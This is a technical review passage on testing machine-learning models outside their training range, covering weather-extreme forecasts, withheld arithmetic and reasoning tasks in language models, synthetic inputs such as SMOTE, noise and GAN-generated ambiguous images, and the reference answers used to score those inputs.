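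The study covers one network and one type of extreme. Sun and colleagues expect other AI weather models to fail in the same way because they learn in the same way, but they call this speculation. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) tested three newer models, which produce many possible forecasts instead of one, on 178 cyclones. The best, FGN, gave better position forecasts than the European physics-based ensemble for about 90 per cent of the 41 storms in 2025 for which the two could be compared. It still tended to underestimate peak winds. These models had strong cyclones in their training data, so the results show progress on rare storms but don't show how the models would perform without such examples.

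### Record-breaking heat, cold and wind

Training 25 networks takes a lot of computation. When the data have dates, a tester can instead take a model trained on data up to a certain year and test it on later events that exceed all earlier ones. *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) does this for the weather models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi. The journal version appeared in April 2026 as *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*.

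A record here is the highest or lowest value in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017 for a given map grid cell and calendar month. In 2020, values on land broke 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. These broken records came from far fewer independent events, because one heatwave breaks records in many neighbouring cells.

The baseline was HRES, a single high-resolution forecast that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts produces by solving the equations of atmospheric physics. The AI models mostly had smaller errors over all weather, but HRES was more accurate on record-breaking heat, cold and wind at nearly all forecast lengths. The AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if their forecasts had a soft limit near the old record, much like the limit on a decision tree's predictions.

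The separation by date was not perfect. GraphCast's 2020 forecasts came from a version trained on data up to 2019. Its developers had used data from 2016 to 2021, which includes the test year, to adjust another version in the comparison. Both overlaps should have favoured the AI models, so they make the finding somewhat stronger.

A more serious problem is that choosing test days by what happened rewards a model that exaggerates. A forecaster who predicts a record every day looks excellent if only record days are scored. Zhang and colleagues therefore also counted false alarms and repeated the comparison on days when the forecasts themselves exceeded the record, and HRES remained ahead.

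Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, argue that the comparison was also unfair because the AI models were trained to minimise squared error, which makes them predict the average of the possible outcomes, while HRES simulates one possible outcome. Suppose the record is 38 °C, and each of ten days has a 30 per cent chance of reaching 40 °C and a 70 per cent chance of reaching only 34 °C. The average is 35.8 °C, so a perfect model of the first type would never forecast a record, although about three days would break it. A model simulating one outcome for each day would forecast about three record days, but often the wrong ones.

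Averaging explains why such AI models forecast too few records, but it explains less well why their errors were larger on the records that did occur. On the 40 °C days in the example, the average is 4.2 degrees too low, for a squared error of 17.6. A simulation picked at random from the same possibilities is right 30 per cent of the time and 6 degrees too low otherwise, for a larger mean squared error of 25.2. Yet HRES had smaller errors than the AI models on records, so averaging is unlikely to be the only cause.

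Wessel and colleagues' own comparison avoids the problem by scoring sets of forecasts against each other. They tested two AI models that produce such sets, WeatherNext 2 (also called FGN) and WeatherGen, against the European Centre's physics-based ensemble on the heat records of 2022. Depending on how far ahead the forecasts were made, 39 to 45 per cent of the records were hotter than every physics-based forecast, compared with 9 to 17 per cent for WeatherNext 2 and 11 to 21 per cent for WeatherGen.

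These are large differences, but a standard statistical correction brought the physics-based ensemble down to 9 to 16 per cent as well, so much of its disadvantage on this measure came from errors that a forecaster can remove afterwards. On scores that also penalise false alarms, the AI models stayed ahead of the corrected ensemble. The results also depended on the reference data. ERA5 shows 622,799 heat records for 2022 and the European Centre's operational analysis shows 795,818, but only 317,268 appear in both. The AI models were clearly ahead when scored against the operational analysis, but not consistently ahead when scored against ERA5. They were also ahead when scored against 5,778 weather stations, though about half of the station records were hotter than all of the AI models' forecasts.

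The newer result does not settle whether the models can extrapolate, and Wessel and colleagues say they have not ruled out limits on extrapolation. A record temperature in London may be ordinary for a summer day in Madrid, which is in the training data. Zhang and colleagues mention that GraphCast predicted Dubai's unprecedented 2024 rainfall well, possibly because similar extremes had occurred in other regions. Sun and colleagues removed strong storms throughout the tropics from the training data, so theirs is the cleaner test of extrapolation, even though the network is older.

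### A hole in the addition table

Addition is a good test for language models because the rule is known, so testers can check any answer. In *Case-Based or Rule-Based*, Hu, Tang and colleagues (2024) took all sums a + b with both numbers from 0 to 99, 10,000 in total. In a method they called leave-square-out, they removed the square of 441 sums in which both numbers were from 40 to 60 and trained on the rest. The training set still held more than 95 per cent of the sums, and every number from the square still appeared there in other combinations.

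A model that has learnt to add should be able to answer the 441 sums in the square without training on them. The model answered all the test sums correctly when the examples were split at random, but its accuracy inside the square dropped sharply when those sums were withheld. The same drop occurred wherever the square was placed, and also in modular addition, addition in base 9, a simple linear formula and word problems about chickens and rabbits. Having the model write out its working did not remove its dependence on nearby examples.

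The models were GPT-2, its medium-sized version and Llama-2-7B, which has 7 billion parameters (the trained numbers in a network). The gap did much more harm here than in the town, partly because an answer of 98 for 52 + 47 is marked wrong even though it is close. A language model also produces its answer as text, and nothing requires its answers to neighbouring sums to be close to each other.

The researchers then changed the training by putting the rule for column addition in the input and teaching the model to recite and apply it one step at a time. After training on numbers of up to five digits, the model added numbers of up to twelve digits with over 95 per cent accuracy, more than 40 percentage points higher than with ordinary written working. The failure was therefore due to the particular model and how it was trained, not to a fixed limit of transformers.

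### Withholding combinations of reasoning steps

Chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a language model writes intermediate steps before its answer, can be tested the same way by withholding whole procedures instead of numbers. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) created artificial tasks with letter strings so that they could control everything in the training data. One basic operation replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. Each task applies two operations in a row, and the model has to write both the intermediate string and the final one.

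Models got 100 per cent of outputs fully right when tested on the pairs of operations they had trained on. In another run, they trained on three of the four possible pairs and were tested on the fourth, moving a letter twice. They got only 0.01 per cent of outputs fully right, even though both operations had appeared in training. When the test also involved an operation absent from training, they got no outputs fully right.

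Zhao and colleagues scored a model's working and its answers separately. The model had trained only on replacing letters and then moving one, and was tested on doing these operations in the opposite order. Its answers were all correct even though its working was all wrong, so scoring only the answers would have suggested perfect generalisation. The model could get the right answer by repeating the procedure from training, because the order of the operations doesn't affect the result (APPLE becomes CCYRN either way).

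The paper also offers a theorem. It bounds the expected loss on the test tasks by

training loss + 2BΔ + B√(ln(1/δ)/2n)

where B is the largest possible loss, n is the number of training examples, 1 − δ is the probability with which the bound holds, and Δ measures the difference between the training and test distributions, from 0 for identical to 1 for no overlap. Withholding a whole type of task makes Δ equal to 1, and the bound is then at least 2B. No loss can exceed B, so the theorem allows any result from perfect to hopeless. The evidence that models fail on new combinations comes from the experiments alone.

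One objection is that results from small models trained only on letter strings are weak evidence about systems trained on much of the written internet. The models built from scratch had between 62,000 and 3 billion parameters. Zhao and colleagues partly addressed this by also fine-tuning LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B, which have 8 and 14 billion parameters, and they report the same general pattern. These models are still small by 2026 standards. The tasks also give a large model little chance to use the varied training that might let it recognise a new combination as something it can already do.

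Including about 0.015 per cent of examples of the missing kind in the fine-tuning data was enough for a model to learn the new combination quickly. A score near zero on a withheld task can therefore mean that the model needs only a few examples of that task to succeed.

### From the withheld range to the range of concern

A withholding test examines a different model from the one people will use, because after testing at 30 °C the town would normally put the hot readings back and train again. The retrained model has a small error at 30 °C and an unknown one at 40 °C. The test measures how well models trained this way tend to predict just outside their data. This helps in choosing between a tree and a network, but it is weaker evidence about one particular network. Two training runs on the same data can give different predictions out of range, which is why Sun and colleagues trained five of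 each.

The withheld range is also closer to the training data than the range of concern. Readings at 30 °C are five degrees above the cut at 25 °C, whereas 40 °C is ten degrees above the last reading. The errors in the test were roughly a quarter to a third of those at 40 °C. For this reason, *Mathematical model extrapolation testing* measures how far the test inputs lie outside the training range, and finds that some models' predictions differ greatly from the true values when that distance is large.

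A tester can cut off the training data at several temperatures and measure how the error grows. When training stops at 20 °C instead of 25, the network's error at 30 °C rises from 2.5 to 10 and the tree's from 12.5 to 20. Both models are then ten degrees out of range, as they would be at 40 °C if trained on all the readings. The network's error at 40 °C is also 10, but the tree's is 40, twice its error in the test, because demand climbs more steeply on hotter days. If something changes only above 30 °C, such as every air conditioner reaching full power, withholding existing readings cannot reveal it.

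Withholding data is itself difficult with large language models, because outsiders often can't say what was in the training data or afford to train again without part of it. Zhao and colleagues give this as a reason for building their models from scratch. Hu and colleagues could withhold the square of sums only from fine-tuning, and the text on which Llama-2 first trained may well have contained 52 + 47 somewhere. Failure is still informative, since any leaked examples should have helped the model, but success is much harder to interpret. If 0.015 per cent of the fine-tuning data can change the result in an artificial task, a tester would have to rule out even a tiny amount of similar data before crediting a model with extrapolation.

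## Making synthetic inputs for the missing ranges

The town has no readings at 40 °C to withhold, so the tester has to make an input for such a day. If temperature is the model's only variable, the tester can type in 40. Most models take several variables, so the tester also has to choose values for the others, such as a humidity and a wind speed that could occur at 40 °C. Methods for making inputs differ in how far they can move from the real data and in how they fill in the other variables. None of them automatically supplies the correct output, and the tester has to find that separately.

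### Points between neighbours

SMOTE moves the least. Chawla, Bowyer and colleagues (2002), in *SMOTE*, designed it for data in which one class is much rarer than the other. For each point x in the rare class, the algorithm finds the k nearest points of the same class (five in the original version), picks one of them at random and computes

new point = x + u(neighbour − x)

where u is a random number between 0 and 1. It repeats this until there are enough new points. In the paper's example, x is (6, 4) and the neighbour is (4, 3). If u is 0.5, the new point is (5, 3.5), halfway between them.

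In the town example, combining a reading at 28 °C with a neighbouring reading at 30 °C gives a new reading at 28 + 2u °C, where u is between 0 and 1, so it is never above 30 °C. Any point made this way is a weighted average of two real points, so it lies inside the convex hull of the real data.

SMOTE can create points in an inner gap only if a point on one side has a neighbour on the other. Suppose the town has a reading at every whole degree except from 13 to 17 °C. The five nearest readings to 12 °C are those from 7 to 11 °C, so with k = 5 SMOTE creates no points in the gap. With k = 7, the neighbours of 12 °C include 18 °C, and interpolating between the two with u = 0.5 gives a synthetic day at 15 °C.

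The paper's text and its pseudo-code describe slightly different algorithms. The text uses one value of u for the whole point, which puts the new point on the line between the two real ones. The pseudo-code draws a new u for each variable. In the example above, draws of 0.1 and 0.9 give (5.8, 3.1), which is well off the line. The pseudo-code version can produce combinations outside the hull, although it never takes any variable beyond its observed range. A tester should check which version their software uses.

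Chawla and colleagues designed SMOTE to add synthetic points to training data. One of their datasets, from mammograms, had 260 calcifications and 10,923 other examples. Copying the rare examples made a decision tree draw small regions around them, whereas adding points between them made it draw larger ones. Removing some of the common examples gave a ROC-AUC of 0.926, and also using SMOTE raised it to at most 0.933. These results are evidence about training on unbalanced classes, and testing a model on a missing range is a different use of SMOTE.

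SMOTE also gives each new point the class of the two real points it was made from, without checking that the label is correct. In a simulation of a can being crushed, Chawla and colleagues noticed that SMOTE could create points under the surface of the metal, where the label "very interesting" no longer applied, so they created fewer synthetic points for that dataset.

### Random noise on real inputs

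Adding random noise to real inputs can go slightly beyond the data, since a 30 °C reading may become 30.8 °C. Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, turn this into a measure of robustness. They take a trained network f and a test set of n inputs x_i with observed outputs y_i, add normally distributed noise ε to the inputs, and compute

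MSE_ε = (1/n) Σ (y_i − f(x_i + ε))²

The result depends on the noise drawn, so the test repeats the draw many times. The measure θ is the smallest value that the error stays at or below with probability 1 − α. With α set to 0.05, the error exceeds θ in only 5 per cent of draws. A smaller θ means a more robust network.

The noise added to each variable has a standard deviation r times the variable's own, and Levene and Harris raised r from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. They left categories such as gender unchanged, because changing a category would make the input a different case, and they rounded the noisy values of variables that take only whole numbers.

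The researchers tested small networks on five datasets: American cancer death rates from 1990 to 2020, flu vaccination rates in 31 countries, medical records for heart disease and breast cancer, and 1,000 images from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The table shows the results with noise added to every numeric value. The third column is calculated from the curves they fitted to the measurements.

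| Dataset | r at which θ is twice the noise-free error | θ at r = 1, as a multiple of the noise-free error | Robustness index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer deaths | 0.05 | 94 | 0.99 |
| Flu vaccination | 0.07 | 52 | 0.66 |
| Breast cancer | 0.30 | 5.2 | 0.40 |
| Heart disease | not reached | 1.9 | 0.28 |
| MNIST | 0.15 | 29 | 0.17 |

The index in the last column is misleading. It ranks the cancer-deaths network as the most robust, although that network's error doubles soonest and rises furthest. This happens because Levene and Harris rescale every fitted curve to run from 0 to 1 before comparing them, which discards the size of the rise. The doubling point is more useful. For cancer deaths, the only input is the calendar year, and r = 0.05 corresponds to moving it by about half a year. (For the first two datasets, they also scored the networks on the same 31 points they had trained on, so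 the noise-free error is probably too low.)

The measure can't test the town's model at 40 °C. When r is 0.1, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.87 °C, and 40 °C is more than eleven standard deviations above the hottest reading. When r is 1, about 2 per cent of the noisy readings pass 40 °C, but the formula still compares each prediction with the demand on the original day. If noise moves a 30 °C reading to 40 °C, the reference answer remains 122.5. A tree that still predicts 122.5 is scored as having no error, while a perfect model is scored as 40 units off. The score makes sense only if the noise is too small to change the correct output much, so it can test the model only close to the data.

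Independent noise also breaks the relationships between variables. An image of a digit with noise added to every pixel is a new combination of values, so it may well be out of range. But a network's accuracy on such images is a poor guide to its accuracy on unfamiliar handwriting.

### Going past the last reading

To leave the range on purpose, a tester can reverse SMOTE's formula and step away from the neighbour:

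new point = x + λ(x − neighbour)

where λ is greater than 0. From 30 °C and a neighbour at 28 °C, this gives 30 + λ(30 − 28), which reaches 40 °C at λ = 5. With a neighbour at 29 °C, the same λ reaches only 35 °C. It is therefore better to choose the temperature first and work out λ for each pair.

With several variables, the formula extends every difference between the two points, including accidental ones. Suppose the relative humidity was 60 per cent on the 28 °C day and 55 per cent on the 30 °C day. At λ = 5, the new day has a temperature of 40 °C and a humidity of 30 per cent, which is plausible. If the humidity on the 28 °C day had been 40 per cent instead, the formula would give 130 per cent, which is impossible. Following a trend fitted to many days would be safer than extending the difference between two.

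A tester can also apply a fixed rule, such as adding 10 °C to every reading. *EXPRTS* (2024) describes a tool that lets users transform time series in a similar way to probe a forecasting model. The tool summarises each series by four features and plots the whole dataset in two dimensions for users to explore.

Changing one variable and leaving the rest alone means assuming that the others would stay the same. For example, if a day at 30 °C has 60 per cent relative humidity and only the temperature is raised to 40 °C, the new day has about 1.7 times as much water vapour, because warm air can hold more water. If the amount of water vapour stayed the same instead, the relative humidity would fall to about 34 per cent. Both days could occur, but people would probably use their air conditioners more on the humid one. The town's readings up to 30 °C don't show which day to test.

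Fitted generators fill in the other variables automatically. They learn how the columns of a table vary together and draw new rows with similar patterns. SDV's *Range Extrapolation*, a documentation page for a commercial generator, explains that by default the generator also learns each column's range from the training data. To generate values outside that range, the user has to specify wider limits before fitting. In the page's example, the training data cover people aged 25 to 60 and the user extends the range to 18 to 100. Rows with extreme ages may be rare in the output, so the user can also request rows with a particular age.

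The user, not the data, sets the new limits. If the table also contains income, it has no examples of how income changes between ages 60 and 90. The generator has to make an assumption about a 90-year-old's income, just as a model has to extrapolate at 40 °C.

### Generators that look for difficult cases

A plausible new input may still be easy for the model being tested, so some methods search for inputs that are difficult for that particular model. *GASTeN* (Cunha, Soares and colleagues, 2023) does this for image classifiers with a generative adversarial network (GAN). In a GAN, a generator turns random numbers into images, and a discriminator learns to distinguish those images from real ones. The generator is trained to make images that the discriminator classifies as real.

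GASTeN first trains a GAN in the usual way. It then adds the classifier under test, which must have two classes, and continues training the generator to minimise

GAN loss + α × |C − 0.5|

where C is the probability that the classifier gives to one of the classes, and α sets the weight of the second term. That term is zero when the classifier is completely undecided. The generator therefore has to make images that look real to the discriminator and ambiguous to the classifier.

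The original method produced few images that met both conditions. Teixeira, Gomes and colleagues, in *GASTeNv2*, went back to a more standard GAN architecture and replaced |C − 0.5| with

½ log v + (C − 0.5)²/2v

where v sets how far from 0.5 the probability may stray. With v = 0.01, the second part is 0 at a probability of 0.5, 0.5 at 0.6 and 8 at 0.9, so images that the classifier finds easy are much more costly.

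They tested both changes on three small classifiers that distinguish handwritten 5s from 3s, with accuracies between 92 and 96 per cent. For each classifier, they generated 10,000 images and counted those with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6. The original GASTeN made 1,579 to 2,620 such images. The new architecture made 4,595 to 6,756 on its own and 5,074 to 6,613 with the new loss, so most of the gain came from the architecture.

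The images became less realistic at the same time. The researchers measured realism by the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower when they are more alike. This distance rose from 6–12 for the original to 21–25 with the new architecture, and to 27–33 with the new loss as well.

Part of this conflict may be unavoidable. *Bayes-TrEx* (2020) describes a search for ambiguous digits among the outputs of a variational autoencoder and a GAN. The search succeeded with the autoencoder, which makes blurrier images, but only rarely with the GAN, whose images are sharper. To check the search method, the researchers used the same GAN with a classifier that is always undecided between two digits, and the search succeeded for all ten pairs they tried. The method was therefore working, and ordinary classifiers seem to be rarely undecided about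 sharp, realistic digits.

Thousands of ambiguous images are hard to interpret one by one. *Finding Patterns in Ambiguity* (Gomes et al., 2024) keeps GASTeN's images within 0.1 of the decision boundary, groups similar ones and picks a representative of each group. A person can then look at these few images to see what kinds of input are ambiguous to the classifier.

### Testing many models on the same difficult images

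GASTeN's images are ambiguous to one classifier but may be clear to another. To make images that could test any model, Teixeira, Gomes and colleagues (2025), in *Hubris Benchmarking with AmbiGANs*, replaced the single classifier with the average output of 50 classifiers that had different architectures and were trained on separate parts of the data. They generated nine sets of 5,000 images, three for each of three tasks: telling 9s from 8s, dresses from T-shirts, and chest X-rays with pneumonia from normal ones.

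They used these images to measure overconfidence in ConvNext and ViT, two well-known image models that they had adapted to each task. Their measure, which they call hubris, is

hubris = 1 − exp(−K_model / K_uniform)

where K_model is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions, between the model's outputs and a constant output of 0.5. K_uniform is the same quantity for outputs spread evenly between 0 and 1. A model that always returns 0.5 has a hubris of 0, one with evenly spread outputs has 0.63, and values near 1 mean that most outputs are far from 0.5.

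Both models were highly overconfident, with hubris values close to 1. ConvNext was on average 3 per cent more accurate than ViT on the original data, but its overconfidence on the ambiguous images was 10 percentage points higher. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have chosen ConvNext without noticing its greater overconfidence.

The images may not be truly ambiguous, because the classifiers' outputs are averaged. An average of 0.5 can mean that all 50 classifiers are undecided, or that half are certain of a 9 and half are certain of an 8. In the second case, the image may be a clear 9 that half the classifiers get wrong, and a new model would be right to be confident that it is a 9.

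An alternative is to generate images that people find ambiguous. *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity* (2022) describes a generator called AmbiGuess that blends two classes, for example by combining a 0 with the top bar of a 7 so that both digits are visible. According to the paper, such images may be impossible in the real world. Some of them are also not ambiguous, including one that most people would call an ankle boot.

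All of these methods search for low-confidence predictions, so they can miss the confident errors that Hein and colleagues found far from the training data. GASTeN and AmbiGANs are also limited because their discriminators learn what real images look like from the available data, and so tend to classify images from a missing range as fake. This makes the two methods better at finding difficult cases near the training data than at reaching new ranges.

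### Difficult cases in forecasting

A tester can gradually morph one real time series into another and watch how a forecasting model's performance changes. Gomes's (2026) talk *Stress Testing Models to Understand their Decisions* lists tsMIST, which uses morphing to analyse a model's sensitivity. If each step is a weighted average of the two series, morphing has the same limit as SMOTE, because no value can exceed the higher of the two original values at that point in time.

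In *Meta-learning and Data Augmentation for Stress Testing Forecasting Models* (2024), Inácio, Cerqueira and colleagues used a method called MAST, which trains one model to predict where a forecasting model will fail. They first trained a boosted-tree forecasting model on 49,794 monthly series from different collections and measured its error over twelve months of each series. They then summarised the earlier part of each series in 42 features, such as its trend, and labelled the 10% of series with the largest percentage errors as stressful.

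These stressful series were too rare for the second model to learn from easily, so Inácio and colleagues added synthetic examples using either SMOTE or ADASYN, a SMOTE variant that concentrates on harder-to-learn examples. They then tested the second model on twelve later months of the real series. The figures below are its ROC-AUC, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Collection | No synthetic examples | SMOTE | ADASYN |
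|---|---|---|---|
| M3 (1,428 series) | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| M4 (48,000 series) | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Tourism (366 series) | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.79 |

The synthetic examples clearly helped, and the gain isn't an artefact of testing on synthetic data, because the test used real series. But the examples are lists of 42 features, not time series, so nobody can run the forecasting model on them. Their "large error" label is also copied from the neighbouring real series. MAST uses SMOTE for its original purpose, to balance training classes, and learns where a model fails among series much like those already seen. *Mast* (2025), the journal version, extends the method to 97,829 series in six collections and to other signs of stress, including high uncertainty.

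### Where information about the missing range can come from

Fitting a better generator to the same data doesn't add information about the missing range. For example, two towns could have identical weather records up to 30 °C, but hotter days could be dry in one and humid in the other. A generator fitted to either town's records would produce the same kind of 40 °C day, which would be wrong for at least one town. The missing information has to come from another source, such as physics, an expert or data from a hotter place.

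Some generators bring in outside information. Gomes describes work that uses Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, to make pictures that a classifier can't identify as either golden retrievers or Labradors. Such a generator was trained on many more pictures than most classifiers, so it may show dogs in settings missing from the classifier's training data. Gomes also warns that synthetic data may introduce new biases and that finding or creating the right test distribution is difficult.

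Simulators can also produce synthetic inputs. In *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection*, Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026) review the use of synthetic images with models that locate objects in pictures. They describe synthetic data as a useful probe because it allows controlled experiments. For example, a tester could render the same street in sunshine and in fog, so that any difference in the model's output comes from the weather.

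The synthetic-to-real gap is the drop in performance when a model trained on synthetic images is used on real ones. A similar gap can affect tests that use synthetic images on a model trained on real ones. For example, a model trained on photographs may miss a car in rendered fog because the rendering looks artificial, and the tester could wrongly blame the fog.

One way to check for this is to generate inputs for a range that also has real data. The town could generate 25 °C days and compare the model's errors on them with its errors on real 25 °C days. A large difference would mean flaws in the generated days affect the score. Similar errors would be reassuring, although the generator could still be worse at 40 °C.

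Synthetic inputs can also be impossible. *SMOTE: Are We Learning to Classify or to Detect Synthetic Data?* (Boudegzdame, Sedki and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a synthetic patient who is 3 years old and weighs 100 kg. Both values are common in hospital records, but not together. Changing columns independently makes such cases likely, and a model's errors on them matter little in practice. A tester can remove inputs that break a known rule, such as that humidity cannot exceed 100 per cent. Removing everything that looks unlike the training data would be a mistake, because it would also remove realistic inputs such as the 40 °C day.

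### Traces that a model can recognise

Synthetic inputs can contain traces of how they were made even when each one looks reasonable. Boudegzdame and colleagues trained a model to predict from prescriptions which intensive-care patients were at risk of bleeding. Only 3.47 per cent of the patients were at risk, so the researchers added synthetic at-risk patients. The model's F1 score, which combines the share of its alarms that are correct with the share of true cases it finds, reached 90 per cent in training, but the model did poorly on the original data. The researchers suspected that it had learnt to recognise synthetic patients, since most of the at-risk patients in its training data were synthetic.

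A neural network trained to separate real at-risk patients from synthetic ones had a ROC-AUC of 0.97 for SMOTE and between 0.97 and 0.99 for three other oversampling methods. Its F1 scores ranged from 0.92 to 0.97.

The paper's method section describes equal numbers of real and synthetic patients in the data behind these scores, but its results section mentions about 95 per cent synthetic. The difference matters because calling every patient synthetic would give an F1 score of 0.67 with equal numbers and 0.97 with 95 per cent synthetic. The other reported figures suggest equal numbers. For SMOTE, the accuracy was 0.92 and Cohen's kappa, which corrects accuracy for chance agreement, was 0.84, exactly what an accuracy of 0.92 gives with balanced classes. The network therefore probably did recognise the synthetic patients.

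The synthetic patients had fewer drugs on average than the real ones, which may have helped the model tell them apart. SMOTE can also leave fractions in columns that should contain only 0 or 1. For example, a synthetic patient halfway between one who takes warfarin and one who doesn't has 0.5 in the warfarin column, a value no real record contains. The experiment shows that such traces are easy to learn, but it doesn't directly show that the original model relied on them. That model did poorly on the original data, as one would expect if it had.

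In a range test, these traces can distort the score either way. A model trained on SMOTE's points may do well on new ones because it has learned their traces, while a model trained only on real patients may fail because its training data never included half a prescription. Testers can use Boudegzdame and colleagues' method to look for traces in the output of any generator. Within the observed range, a ROC-AUC near 0.5 means that the detector can't distinguish real inputs from synthetic ones. The town has no real days at 40 °C for comparison, so testers can't run this check on the inputs they most want to verify.

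## Where the correct answers for synthetic inputs come from

To measure a model's accuracy on a synthetic 40 °C day, the tester needs a reference answer, but nobody has measured the town's demand at 40 °C. The answer has to come from another model, a simulation or an assumption, and any error in that answer distorts the score.

Suppose the tester draws a straight line through the readings at 28 °C (116.9) and 30 °C (122.5) and extends it to 40 °C. The line rises 2.8 units per degree, so it gives 122.5 + 10 × 2.8 = 150.5. Against this answer, the ReLU network's prediction of 152.5 appears to be wrong by 2 units. The true demand is 162.5, so the prediction is actually wrong by 10. A model that correctly predicted 162.5 would appear to be wrong by 12 and would rank below the network.

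The table shows how far off each model seems to be at 40 °C under different reference answers.

| Reference answer | Tree (122.5) | ReLU network (152.5) | Gaussian process (107.5) | Perfect model (162.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True demand: 162.5 | 40 | 10 | 55 | 0 |
| Continued line: 150.5 | 28 | 2 | 43 | 12 |
| Copy of the nearest reading: 122.5 | 0 | 30 | 15 | 40 |
| Training mean: 107.5 | 15 | 45 | 0 | 55 |

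Every wrong method of producing reference answers gives the best score to the model built on the same assumption. Two of these methods, copying the nearest reading and using the training mean, rank the perfect model last.

Errors in the reference answers do less harm if they are random. Write f for the model's prediction, y for the true value and r for the reference answer. The mean squared error that the tester measures is

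mean (f − r)² = mean (f − y)² + mean (r − y)² − 2 × mean (f − y)(r − y)

The tester wants to measure the model's real error, mean (f − y)². Errors in the reference answers add the same amount, mean (r − y)², to every model's score, so this term doesn't affect the ranking. The ranking can change because of the product (f − y)(r − y), which is positive when the model and the reference answer are wrong in the same direction. If the reference errors are random and average zero, the product averages close to zero over a large test and the ranking stays the same. For the network at 40 °C, the two errors are −10 and −12, so the formula gives 100 + 144 − 240 = 4, the square of the apparent error of 2.

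### Answers copied from neighbours

SMOTE gives a synthetic point the same class as the two neighbouring points it was made from. If the output is a number, a tester can average the neighbours' outputs, using the same proportions as for the inputs. For example, averaging the readings at 28 and 30 °C equally gives a demand of 119.7 at 29 °C, where the true demand is 119.6. Averaged outputs are therefore accurate enough between close neighbours on a smooth curve.

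Copying the nearest answer labels the 40 °C day, which is outside the range, as 122.5. The tester could instead apply the reversed SMOTE formula to the output as well as the temperature. With λ = 5, that gives 122.5 + 5 × (122.5 − 116.9) = 150.5, which is exactly the value on the continued line. Using the formula this way therefore means assuming that demand rises in a straight line, even though the formula looks neutral.

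### A generator that also produces the answer

A generator can produce the answer along with the input if it models the outcome as another column of the table. 3S Testing, which van Breugel, Imrie and colleagues proposed in *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* (2023), works this way. The tester trains a generator on the real test set, uses it to produce records from a particular group or with shifted values, and scores the model against the generated outcomes. The researchers used CTGAN, a GAN designed for tables.

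The method mainly addresses a shortage of test records. Suppose a test set contains 20 people from a small group, and the model is right for 80 per cent of such people. The accuracy measured on those 20 has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/20), or about 9 percentage points. A generator can use patterns from the rest of the data to produce thousands of records for the group, which reduces the sampling error but adds the generator's own errors. This improves the estimate if those patterns also hold in the small group. If the group is different, the generator may miss the difference and make the model look better than it is.

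Van Breugel and colleagues tested the method on five datasets from medicine and finance. They approximated each model's true accuracy using a large set of additional real records. The synthetic estimates were closer to this figure than those from the ordinary test set, especially for small groups. For groups defined by two features at once, such as young women, the average error was 11.9 for 3S and 20.3 for the real test set, apparently in percentage points. With an average error of about 12 points, the 3S estimate for any one group is still rough.

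3S also gives an interval for each estimate. The tester trains several generators from different random starting weights, measures the model's accuracy on data from each, and takes the average plus or minus two standard deviations. If five generators gave accuracies of 78, 80, 81, 83 and 88 per cent, the interval would be 82 ± 7.6. Over 20 random splits of the data, intervals from five or ten generators contained the nearly true accuracy more often than intervals from resampling the real test set, and were narrower.

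However, this interval reflects only the disagreement among the generators. If five generators all continued the town's demand in a straight line, each would label the 40 °C day as about 150.5. The interval for the network's error would then be narrow and close to 2, so it would not include the real error of 10.

To simulate a distribution shift, the tester changes how one or more columns are distributed and lets the generator fill in the others, including the outcome. This assumes the other columns depend on the changed ones as before. In the first experiment, the researchers shifted one column at a time. Selecting real test records to mimic the shift gave accuracy estimates that were off by 16 to 25 points on average, depending on the dataset, and 3S's estimates were more accurate. The shifted column always stayed between its observed minimum and maximum, though.

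The second experiment used a real shift, from American to British patients with prostate cancer. The researchers trained the models and the generator on the American patients, then estimated how accurately the models would predict deaths among the British ones. The generator received the British distribution of some features and filled in the rest. Averaged over seven kinds of model, the estimates were off by 0.023, while using the accuracy on American patients as the estimate gave an error of 0.258. (The seven errors listed for that baseline average 0.243, which hardly changes the comparison.) 3S also ranked the models correctly. It beat three specialised methods, whose errors ranged from 0.201 to 0.249, although those methods used all the features of the British patients.

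These results are impressive for a real shift, but they aren't evidence about extrapolation in any single variable. The American patients were 37 to 95 years old, the British patients were 44 to 95, and the other listed features had the same ranges in both datasets. Van Breugel and colleagues caution that the estimates depend on the assumed shift, especially when the shift is large or there is little data on the new population.

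### A lower bound on the true error

3S has no guarantee that its estimate is close to the truth. Hoang Thanh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Using Synthetic Data to estimate the True Error*, prove a bound that holds with a chosen probability. They divide the space of inputs and answers into areas, normally one around each real test point, and compare the model's loss on real and synthetic points in the same area. The bound is

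true error ≥ (√(F − ε − B + D) − √D)²

where F is the model's average loss on the synthetic points, and ε is the average difference in loss between synthetic and real points in the same area. B and D allow for chance. B is smaller when the synthetic points are spread evenly over many areas, and D shrinks as the number of synthetic points grows.

For example, a tester might have 500 real test points and 50,000 synthetic points spread evenly around them. If the largest possible loss is 1 and the tester accepts about 80 per cent confidence, B is about 0.04 and D about 0.0001. If ε is 0.08, a model that is wrong on 30 per cent of the synthetic points then has a true error of at least 17 per cent.

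The theorem requires that the real test points are independent draws from the real distribution, that the model is not perfect, and that F is at least ε + B. It also requires the synthetic points to fall into each area as often as real data would. This last condition holds only approximately in practice, because Hoang Thanh and colleagues estimate these frequencies from the generator and then adjust the counts to make them more even.

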